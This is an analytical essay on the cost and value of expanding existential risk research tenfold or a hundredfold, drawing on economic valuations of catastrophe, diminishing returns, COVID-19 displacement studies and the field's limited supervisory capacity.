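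The number of researchers worldwide is also growing, so an expanding field need not take anyone from an existing post. At 4.4 per cent a year, the world gains about half a million researchers annually. A tenfold expansion would add 4,500 people, equal to about three days of that growth, and a hundredfold expansion would add 49,500, equal to about five weeks.

Much of the growth in researcher numbers, however, is outside the regions where the field is concentrated. Jehn and colleagues find that most existential risk research comes from the United States and the UK. The number of researchers is growing by only 2.9 per cent a year in Europe and North America, compared with 5.7 per cent in eastern and south-eastern Asia. A hundredfold expansion of the field would take up about four months of growth in Europe and North America. That is still modest for a region with nearly five million researchers,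 but most of the new researchers there will be engineers, medical scientists and others with no obvious reason to change subject.

University money is growing more slowly than the research workforce. The OECD reports that spending on research in higher education grew by close to 2 per cent in real terms in 2024, or around $7 billion a year. A tenfold expansion of existential risk research would take up three months of that growth, and a hundredfold expansion would take up nearly three years. If all $20 billion for the hundredfold expansion went to universities in the United States, it would equal 17 per cent of the $118 billion they now spend on research.

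The effect on other research also depends on where the money comes from. A donor who would otherwise have spent it outside research adds to the total, but a government with a fixed research budget has to cut something else. Research budgets in many countries are now shrinking. Across the OECD, governments cut them by 4.1 per cent in real terms in 2024, and budgets for energy and the environment fell by 8 per cent. In the nine countries that had reported for 2025 by March 2026, research budgets fell by over 5 per cent, with a drop of 7.9 per cent in the United States. A new government programme on existential risk would have to compete with subjects that are already losing funding, even if its cost were a negligible share of the world total.

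These shares don't depend on how fast the field expands. If its output kept growing at the recent rate of 23 per cent a year, it would reach ten times its 2023 level by about 2034 and a hundred times by about 2045. Longview's $1.5 billion would raise funding about tenfold in a single year.

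## How much existential risk research would be worth paying for?

If the field now spends about $200 million a year, a tenfold expansion would cost an extra $1.8 billion a year, which is little for the world as a whole. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how much it is worth paying to make a catastrophe less likely, and some of their estimates run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Research would account for only part of that spending, because the estimates cover anything that might lower the risk, including vaccines, laboratory safety and arms control.

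### What a lower risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Jones, an economist at Stanford, doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. But many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, and he asks how much the same kind of reasoning would justify spending to reduce it.

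US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

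In Jones's model, people give up some consumption over a period of years, and at the end of it humanity either dies out or survives. Spending lowers the chance of extinction. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar spent on safety is worth the same as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, that level satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

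Jones works through a simplified case:

- **Effectiveness is 0.01.** If spending rises by 1 per cent, the risk falls by 0.01 per cent of itself.
- **The risk is 1 per cent.**
- **The value of life is 180.** This is $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption.

Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP, or roughly $1,500 a year for each American.

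The full model adds a limit on how much risk spending can remove. In the baseline case, the limit is half of the 1 per cent risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations.

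However, the baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit of the whole ten-year programme with only one year of its cost. If all ten years were counted, even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, so the best level of spending in the baseline case would be zero. Spending would also be worthwhile in fewer of the simulations. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the 1 per cent conclusion.

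Spending can still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, the first dollar would return about two dollars. The simplified case also still supports spending, though less of it. Its 1.8 per cent of GDP, spread over ten years, becomes about 0.18 per cent a year, or some $50 billion annually for the United States, which is still 250 times the field's present funding.

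In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of valuation to a list of policies. They aim to show that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to present choices. They object that if the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, as longtermists argue, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

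They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one caused by AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. That gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

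Their policies include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
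2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7 per cent of its value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

This calculation is much more cautious than Jones's, because it uses a low value of life and a high discount rate and ignores everyone outside the United States. Its weak point is the assumption that the policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but they offer little evidence for it. The policies would still pay for themselves if they prevented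 a catastrophe in one world in 1,600.

The evidence for the pandemic policies, which cost about $30 billion a year, is firmer. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, even if no pandemic could kill billions of people.

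### From mitigation to research

Both calculations are about mitigation, meaning everything that lowers the risk. Jones mentions safety research only at the end, where he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), where 3 OOMs means a factor of a thousand, presents Jones's result as the amount the United States should spend on AI safety. But Jones's model would count a dollar spent on guarding or inspecting a data centre just as it counts a dollar spent on a research paper.

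Shulman and Thornley's budget suggests how the money might be divided. Its priced items total $319.6 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for pandemics, including $122 billion for a network to detect new diseases. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, or 3 per cent of the total. That is up to $1 billion a year, about seven times what Moorhouse and colleagues thought philanthropists were giving to AI safety in 2023. So even a programme of several hundred billion dollars may increase research on AI only several-fold, although some of the pandemic money would also pay for research.

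A tenfold expansion of the field would cost an extra $18 billion over a decade. If lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, as they estimate, the expansion would pay for itself by lowering that chance by about 0.003 percentage points, or one in 36,000. A hundredfold expansion would cost about $198 billion and would need to lower it by about 0.03 percentage points, or one in 3,300.

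Those thresholds are low, but nobody has measured whether the field could meet them. Research lowers risk only when somebody acts on it, so its value depends on how much other people will spend on mitigation. If a government were about to spend $400 billion on Shulman and Thornley's policies, research that made them 1 per cent more effective would be worth about $6.5 billion. If the government weren't going to spend anything, the same research would be worth much less, unless it persuaded the government to spend.

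### Diminishing returns

The break-even figures assess the expansion as a whole, but the last dollar in a large field usually achieves less than the first. In Jones's simplified model, every 1 per cent rise in spending removes the same fraction of the risk, so a dollar does far more when the budget is tiny. The first dollars have no such advantage in the full model, which is why its baseline fails once all ten years of cost are included.

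The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) that the benefit of research tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it:

*B* = *a* ln *R* + *b*

*B* is the total benefit, *R* is the resources invested so far, and *a* and *b* are constants for the field. Doubling *R* adds *a* ln 2 to the benefit, whether the field goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. One more dollar adds *a*/*R*, so it achieves a tenth as much in a field that has had ten times as much investment, if *a* is the same.

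To see the reasoning behind the formula, suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that solving any one is equally useful. Researchers who start with the cheapest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last. Each later group brings the same benefit as the one before it but costs ten times as much.

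Some evidence supports this pattern. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that scientists were making first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially, as the formula predicts. Cotton-Barratt adds that US approvals of new drugs have stayed roughly steady despite exponentially growing spending. He presents the law as a good first approximation and says it can fail at the start and end of a field.

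Existential risk research is still new, so its returns may be better than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. A new field that grew tenfold would then have about three times as many first-rate contributors. But counting them may not be a reliable way to measure progress.

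Cotton-Barratt points out that the formula also assumes no single discovery matters far more than all the others. That may be wrong for AI safety. If one method of controlling advanced AI would remove most of the danger, the benefit would come all at once when somebody found it, and a smooth curve could at best describe the chance of finding it by a given date.

### Critical size

Some activities achieve little until they reach a certain size. A half-built telescope can't find asteroids, and a lone researcher has nobody to check her work. Returns on such activities follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives solar power as an example, because each round of investment cut costs and sped up adoption, which made further investment more effective. But this example comes from manufacturing, and it doesn't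 show that a research field has a critical size.

A simple formula for this kind of growth is *B* = *R*² / (*R*² + *K*²), where *K* is the size at which the field achieves half of its maximum possible benefit. The table below uses an invented value for *K*, five times the field's present size. It shows the benefit of the average extra dollar in an expansion as a percentage of the benefit of one more dollar today.

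| Expansion | Logarithmic | Square root | Critical size at five times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 69% | 83% | 134% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 48% | 114% |
| Hundredfold | 5% | 18% | 13% |

Under the logarithmic rule, the average dollar of a tenfold expansion does about a quarter as much good as the next dollar would today, so a donor should start with a small increase and stop when the money would do more good elsewhere. With the critical size in the table, each extra dollar does more good than the last until the field is about three times its present size, and less after that. A funder who can expand the field to about its critical size therefore gets more for each dollar than one who can pay only for a small increase, who might do better to support something else.

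Almost any version favours a tenfold expansion over a hundredfold one by benefit per dollar. However, the percentages don't show how much a dollar achieves today. If it achieves almost nothing, even a high percentage of that benefit would be negligible.

### What neglect can prove

Advocates treat neglect as a sign of opportunity mainly because of the logarithmic rule. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives priority to problems that are big, solvable and neglected. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems do what their developers intend, and keeping them in check if they don't), and that the number for many other risks is in the tens.

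OECD governments budget about 440 times as much for health research as the whole field of existential risk research spends. If *a* were the same for both, a dollar would achieve about 440 times as much in existential risk research. But *a* depends on how important a field's problems are and how easy it is to make progress on them, and neither can be inferred from the field's size. For example, hardly any mathematicians try to square the circle, but more work on it would achieve nothing, because Ferdinand von Lindemann showed in 1882 that it can't be done.

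The reason for the neglect therefore matters. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh gives several reasons that have nothing to do with how hard the problems are. Future generations have the most to lose from extinction but can't vote or pay for protection. Every country benefits when one country lowers the risk, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Companies profit from making a technology more powerful, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to other people. If these are the main causes, good opportunities may well have gone unused.

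Bostrom's explanation is less encouraging. He thinks academics avoid existential risk partly because standard scientific methods don't suit it, which would make *a* smaller as well as *R*. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and we can't tell them apart by counting papers or dollars.

It is also unclear what *R* should include. Under the rule, returns fall because earlier researchers have solved the easier problems, and people outside the field, such as virologists who work on detecting new diseases, may have solved some of them. If the relevant total is nearer the cautious broad figure of $13 billion than the narrow one of $200 million, the next dollar achieves about 1/65 as much as the narrow figure implies. The broad figure is a guess, and the right one will differ by question, since scholars have done much more work on how diseases spread than on how survivors of a global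 collapse might rebuild.

### Is the value astronomical?

Advocates who count future generations can accept very low returns, because Bostrom calculates that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad argues that such figures are far too high in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He accepts the moral assumptions of those he criticises, including that a future life counts as much as a present one, but disputes their calculation.

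His first complaint is about the time span in Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies 10<sup>16</sup> future lives by a reduction in risk of 10<sup>−8</sup>. Humanity gets those lives only if it survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million. Many advocates put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. A reduction that sounds tiny over the whole future therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

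Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model to estimate the value of reducing extinction risk. Let each century of human life have the value *v*, and let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. Suppose this century's risk falls by a fraction *f* and later risks stay the same. The gain is *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

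Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Pessimism about the risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it, though most people would expect it to. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism weakens the case.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 per cent. With the most favourable of their three estimates of that risk, a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. The cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 when Thorstad assumes that total existential risk is 20 per cent per century and that the money reduces risk only in this century. That is still cheap for a government that will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year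 of life, but the best global health charities can provide one for about $100. With the other two estimates, the cost ranges from $35,000 to $3.1 million.

Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be nearly as large as advocates suppose. In one projection, by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Bostrom's figure is several hundred thousand times larger. The projection is fragile because it holds birth rates steady for centuries, and Thorstad grants that it could be wrong.

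He thinks the best reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". If the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, surviving the next few generations secures a very long future. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent instead, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably die out before the period ends.

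Advocates give several reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail. He objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, although most of the feared dangers come from new technology. He also objects that it assumes societies spend their money well. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

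Thorstad's doubts are reasonable, but an advocate doesn't need to be sure of a time of perils. These values are averages over possible futures, so someone who thinks the case worth 160 centuries has a one in ten chance of being right should value the action at 16 centuries or more. His objection has full force only if a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely, and a lack of good arguments for a fall doesn't show that it is.

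*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that Thorstad's argument fails. It notes that economists already allow for extinction when they value the future. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. If that rate never changed, the whole future would be worth only nine or ten times as much as one century in Thorstad's simple model, so the disagreement is largely about whether the risk will fall.

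Another reply is to leave the far future out of the calculation. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but not astronomically so, and in his model the value is still large by ordinary standards. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of life for all of humanity. Shulman and Thornley's calculation also hardly depends on later generations, since about 80 per cent of the American life-years it counts belong to people already alive. Thorstad's objections therefore barely change the break-even point for a tenfold expansion, which remains about a one in 30,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within ten years.

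## Does rapid growth in one subject take researchers from others?

A tenfold expansion of existential risk research would need about 4,500 more people, most of whom would otherwise have worked on something else. The effect on other subjects depends on what that work would have been. If a biologist gives up malaria research to study engineered diseases, malaria research loses a scientist unless her university can replace her, whereas recruiting a graduate who would have gone into banking takes no one from other academic subjects.

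Research on COVID-19 is the largest recent case of rapid growth in one subject. Hundreds of thousands of scientists published on it within months. Research on other subjects kept growing, though more slowly, and some medical research shrank. Lockdowns probably caused part of the slowdown and decline, so the pandemic is an imperfect guide to the effects of a planned expansion.

### How a growing subject takes from others

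Rapid growth in one subject can hurt others in four ways. Funders may give it a larger share of a fixed grant budget, established researchers may switch to it, students may choose it over other subjects, and journals may spend their reviewers' time on its papers.

Money from outside research fully protects other subjects only from losing grants. Suppose a government has $100 million for research and gives $5 million of it to existential risk, leaving $95 million for everyone else. If a philanthropist supplies the $5 million instead, the others still have their $100 million. But the gift has to be new to research. If the philanthropist funds it by closing a malaria research programme, the money has still been taken from other research.

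Outside money can't create experienced researchers, though. If it pays for an epidemiologist to move to the growing field, her old department keeps the money for her salary and can hire a successor. It will probably recruit from another department, which then has to fill its own vacancy, and so on until one hires a newly qualified researcher. Academia gains a researcher, but epidemiology has replaced an experienced one with a beginner. If the money came out of the department's own budget, it couldn't hire a successor.

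The same is largely true of students. A donor who pays for extra doctoral places lets a university train people it would have turned away. But the strongest applicants would have found a place anyway, and some of them will now choose existential risk over subjects such as the philosophy of science.

Money helps least with peer review, which academics mostly do unpaid. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals for existential risk research. These would give authors somewhere to publish, but the editors would still need climate scientists and philosophers to review the papers.

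| What other subjects may lose | If a fixed budget pays for the growth | If new outside money pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | They lose what the growing subject gains. | They lose nothing. |
| Established researchers | Researchers leave and their old departments may be unable to replace them. | Researchers leave, but their old departments can hire successors, usually less experienced ones. |
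| Students | Doctoral places move to the growing subject. | The number of places rises, but some of the best applicants choose differently. |
| Reviewers' time | Reviewers have more papers to read. | Reviewers have more papers to read. |

### The turn to COVID-19 research

In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) searched Scopus and found that 720,801 people had published on COVID-19 by 1 August 2021. That was more than 7 per cent of everyone who had published any scientific work since the start of 2020. The team gave each established author a home subject, based on what that person had mostly published before.

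No other recent epidemic had attracted as many scientists as COVID-19. Among people with at least five papers, 245,222 published on it in 2020. Research on HIV and AIDS gained 17,968 new authors in 2016, its highest yearly total.

Doctors were the most likely to move into COVID-19 research. Thirty-seven per cent of specialists in emergency and critical care medicine published on the disease, compared with 1.7 per cent of physicists and astronomers. But all 174 specialisms in the study had at least one researcher who did. One expert on solar cells, for example, wrote about its spread among healthcare workers. Twenty-eight per cent of authors did most of their COVID-19 work outside the three specialisms in which they had published most.

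These counts make the shift look larger than it was, because one paper was enough for an author to be counted. Some authors only described how the pandemic had affected their usual work. Ioannidis and colleagues say they can't tell whether researchers dropped their earlier work or wrote about COVID-19 on top of it. The share of papers is a slightly better measure of effort, and only 3.7 per cent of those published in the period were about COVID-19.

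The most cited scientists were twice as likely as other established authors to publish on COVID-19 (18.7 per cent against 9.3 per cent). They also publish more, which gives them more chances to include a paper on it. Still, a headcount may understate what a subject loses when its researchers turn to a new one.

#### What happened to other research

Journals published more articles on subjects other than COVID-19 during the pandemic than before it. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 17 million papers from 2019 to 2022. The number of non-COVID journal articles rose from 3.64 million in 2019 to 3.90 million in 2020, 4.09 million in 2021 and 4.10 million in 2022.

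Growth slowed after 2019. That year, journals published about 7,260 more of these articles each month than the month before, but from 2020 on, the monthly increase was only 1,385. However, one year is a short baseline, and growth came close to stopping only in 2022, when the number of COVID-19 articles was also falling. The delay might mean that something else was responsible, or that scientists started fewer projects in 2020 and so had fewer results to publish two years later.

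The life sciences seem to have suffered more. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, compared papers from 2019 and 2020 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They divided the literature into 28,318 topics and scored each by the share of its 2020 papers that also dealt with COVID-19. Loss of taste, for example, scored 96 per cent. They then compared topics that scored below 20 per cent with those above 80.

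| Type of paper | Change in unrelated topics | Growth in the most closely related topics, relative to unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | down 10% | 6.6-fold |
| All papers, weighted by how often other papers cite the journal | down 16% | 8.7-fold |
| Papers on clinical trials | down 24% | 2.1-fold |
| Papers that list a grant | down 13% | 3.5-fold |

Riccaboni and Verginer conclude that COVID-19 displaced other biomedical research. Their design is well suited to measuring the gap that opened between topics related and unrelated to COVID-19, because anything that affected both equally cancels out. It is much weaker at measuring the fall in research on unrelated topics, which it estimates by comparing one year with the next. Closed laboratories would have reduced output on those topics even if nobody had changed topic. So would journals that published COVID-19 papers faster and delayed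 others, as the paper acknowledges.

The number of clinical trial papers fell by a quarter in 2020, but there were too few papers on COVID-19 trials to have displaced that many others. Of the 8,485 clinical trial papers PubMed listed that year, 212 were about COVID-19. Disruption in hospitals is a more likely cause, since drug companies and hospitals had suspended 1,200 trials by July 2020 and doctors had patients to treat.

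The evidence on grants gives stronger reason to worry that a growing subject will use money meant for other research. In the topics closest to COVID-19, the number of papers that listed a grant from before 2019 grew 3.1-fold, almost as much as the number that listed any grant. The older grants were awarded before the disease existed, so they can't have been meant for research on it. Riccaboni and Verginer infer that older grants paid for much of the new research. If so, scientists redirected part of a fixed budget to COVID-19 without any decision by the funders.

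It is harder to tell how much other topics lost as a result. The paper reports that the number of papers listing older grants fell by 13 per cent in unrelated topics, but its table of results implies a fall of 23 per cent. Both figures overstate the loss, because grants expire, so fewer papers list the old ones each year.

Journals also showed signs of strain. Ioannidis and colleagues write that the surge in papers put extra pressure on peer reviewers, who were already scarce. Whitaker and colleagues measured how quickly journals published preprints, which are papers posted online before review. Their estimates imply that journals published preprints on other subjects at a rate about a quarter lower during the pandemic than in 2019. Overworked reviewers would explain this, but so would a rise in weak preprints.

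### The dip of 2020 and the limits of the comparison

Some existential risk researchers may also have moved to studying COVID-19. The field published fewer papers in 2020, while the world's total output of scientific papers did not fall. Jehn and colleagues suggest this shift as one possible explanation in their journal article, and Jehn calls it the likely one in a later summary. However, they didn't trace what individual researchers did that year, and the field publishes so little that a few delayed papers could also cause a visible dip.

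A planned expansion would differ from the pandemic in several ways, most of which would make it less disruptive. Lockdowns stopped research that had no connection with COVID-19, whereas expanding existential risk research would not involve closing laboratories. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on research activities*, a survey of Italian academics, cites estimates that university staff lost 24 per cent of their research productivity on average, and laboratory scientists up to 40 per cent. In the UK, more than 1,500 academic trainees moved to full-time clinical work.

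Planned growth can also allow time to train new researchers. In 2020 there was no time to train anyone, so scientists who already had other projects did almost all the early work on Covid-19. A closer precedent would be a deliberate expansion, such as the doubling of the US medical research budget around the turn of the century.

About 160 times as many people published on COVID-19 as a tenfold expansion of existential risk research would recruit. A hundredfold expansion would recruit a fifteenth as many people as published on COVID-19. These comparisons somewhat overstate the difference, because a person who wrote one paper on COVID-19 spent much less time on it than a full-time recruit would spend on a new field. But if the world's other research kept growing despite the shift in 2020, a tenfold expansion of existential risk research is very unlikely to reduce it.

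Growth in existential risk research would probably take researchers from other subjects for longer than the pandemic did. A cancer researcher who wrote two papers on COVID-19 could return to cancer research afterwards, but one who accepts a permanent post in existential risk research probably won't.

### What it takes to move a scientist

Scientists turned to COVID-19 because it was urgent and was disrupting their own lives. In ordinary times, a funder who wants scientists to change topic has to offer them something, usually a grant. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how large the offer has to be.

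Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied competitions run by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. In each one, the agency set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the topic and checked who applied. The more money scientists pass up because a topic is unfamiliar, the more they must dislike switching to it.

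Scientists strongly dislike changing research direction. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an article about the study, Myers writes that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change direction by 30 per cent. That is more than any of the agency's common grants provides, yet changes of that size were common in his data.

At $4 million each, recruiting 4,500 established scientists would cost $18 billion, or ten years of the extra spending in a tenfold expansion. That price is unrealistically high for existential risk research, because a philosopher needs very little of the staff, animals and equipment that a medical laboratory needs. Most of the $4 million would also pay for research, rather than compensate scientists for the inconvenience of changing subject. Myers finds that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because they attract more productive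 scientists.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected applications far more than money did. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. If a foundation offers grants for research on engineered pandemics, the applicants will mostly be virologists and epidemiologists. The difficulty of changing subject therefore protects most of academia and concentrates the loss of researchers in the few subjects closest to existential risk research.

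Those losses may not last. Myers also compared scientists who had submitted equally good proposals but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Short grants thus take researchers from neighbouring subjects only temporarily. A funder who wants to keep them would have to pay for longer, which would prolong the loss to their old subjects.

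#### How good is the work after a move?

Researchers who change topic also tend to do less influential work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) found that the further new papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work, the less impact they had. This was also true of scientists who turned to COVID-19.

If this penalty reflects the quality of the work, a move does more harm than a headcount would show, because the old subject loses a person working at full strength and the new one gains somebody less effective, at least for a while. But impact here depends heavily on citations, and a newcomer may attract few of them because nobody in the subject knows her yet. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version, praises the data but says the study doesn't sufficiently explore the benefits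 of changing topic. It also questions measuring distance by journals rather than by fields.

A popular subject can make up for some of the penalty for switching subjects. COVID-19 articles had received an average of 16 citations by March 2023, compared with four for other articles from the same years. Newcomers to existential risk research can't count on that much attention, so they would have less reason to accept the risk of switching.

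Recruiting students avoids only some of these problems. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants for doctoral study face a penalty if they want to change discipline, even before they have a reputation to lose. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work.

The penalty in admissions was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. Existential risk research has few people who could write such letters, but many of its students could stay within their own discipline and write, for example, a philosophy thesis on human extinction.

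### Where the strain would fall

A thousand extra researchers would be about 0.01 per cent of the world's total. If all of them came from one specialism of 10,000 people, that specialism would lose 10 per cent of its staff.

If a thousand researchers left a specialism, the damage would depend on how quickly they left. Suppose the specialism trains 500 new researchers a year. If the thousand leave within a year, it needs two years' worth of new researchers to replace them. If they leave over ten years, it loses 100 a year, a fifth of the number it trains, and could replace them by training slightly more.

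Existential risk research draws on fields that differ enormously in size, including machine learning, climate modelling, moral philosophy, infectious disease research, agricultural science, economics, psychology and international relations. Figures from Ioannidis and colleagues can be used to compare the sizes of five specialisms close to its work on ethics and disease.

| Specialism | Active authors | Share who published on COVID-19 | Loss if 100 people left | Loss if 1,000 people left |
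|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied ethics | 2,696 | 30% | 3.7% | 37% |
| Epidemiology | 3,830 | 31% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Virology | 31,279 | 32% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Public health | 31,577 | 26% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Microbiology | 80,988 | 23% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The counts include only people with at least five papers and place each person in one specialism. Many epidemiologists probably appear under public health, and many moral philosophers under philosophy, so the two smallest groups are larger than the counts show. Even so, virology could lose several hundred people to existential risk research without much harm, while the loss of a hundred would noticeably affect applied ethics.

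If a tenth of the recruits in a tenfold expansion were moral philosophers, they would number 450, or about a sixth of the number of applied ethicists in the table. The one-tenth share is invented, but it is plausible because philosophers helped to found existential risk research. Philosophy trains more people than it has permanent posts for, so with outside money the new field could hire many who would otherwise have left the subject. It would still compete for the much smaller number of experienced philosophers who can supervise them.

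Machine learning is a far larger subject, and about a quarter of existential risk papers are already about AI. If the same share of recruits came from machine learning, that would be about 1,100 people. The loss would affect universities more than the subject's size suggests, because companies have already hired many university AI researchers, and those who remain also have to teach.

Climate science could probably spare researchers for work on existential risk, but only a few groups model the effects of nuclear war on the climate and on harvests. Hiring from one of these groups might weaken it without adding any new research. If existential risk funders instead paid for the groups' existing work, no group would lose a researcher, but existential risk research would appear to grow without producing anything more.

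A tenfold expansion could therefore strain moral philosophy and university machine learning departments, but it would hardly affect most other subjects. A hundredfold expansion with the same mix of people would need 4,950 more moral philosophers, nearly twice the number of applied ethicists in the table. The field couldn't recruit that many from existing posts and would have to train most of them itself.

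## How fast can a small field take in money and people?

Existential risk research may be unable to make good use of a sudden increase in money, mainly because few people in the field can supervise newcomers. The field can absorb some growth, since its output of papers has grown quickly. But its best-known centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, left much of its largest grant unspent and closed in April 2024.

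### What a small field lacks

The shortage of supervisors is the most serious problem. Jehn and colleagues found that many of the field's most prolific authors worked at four organisations, including FHI. They add that this concentration makes it hard for researchers outside the United States and the UK to start working on the subject.

*Bottlenecks and solutions for the x-risk ecosystem*, a 2018 forum post, ranked a shortage of senior people as the field's most urgent problem, followed by a shortage of promising projects. Bringing in junior people came last of four, because organisations couldn't make good use of them without more senior staff and more projects worth doing.

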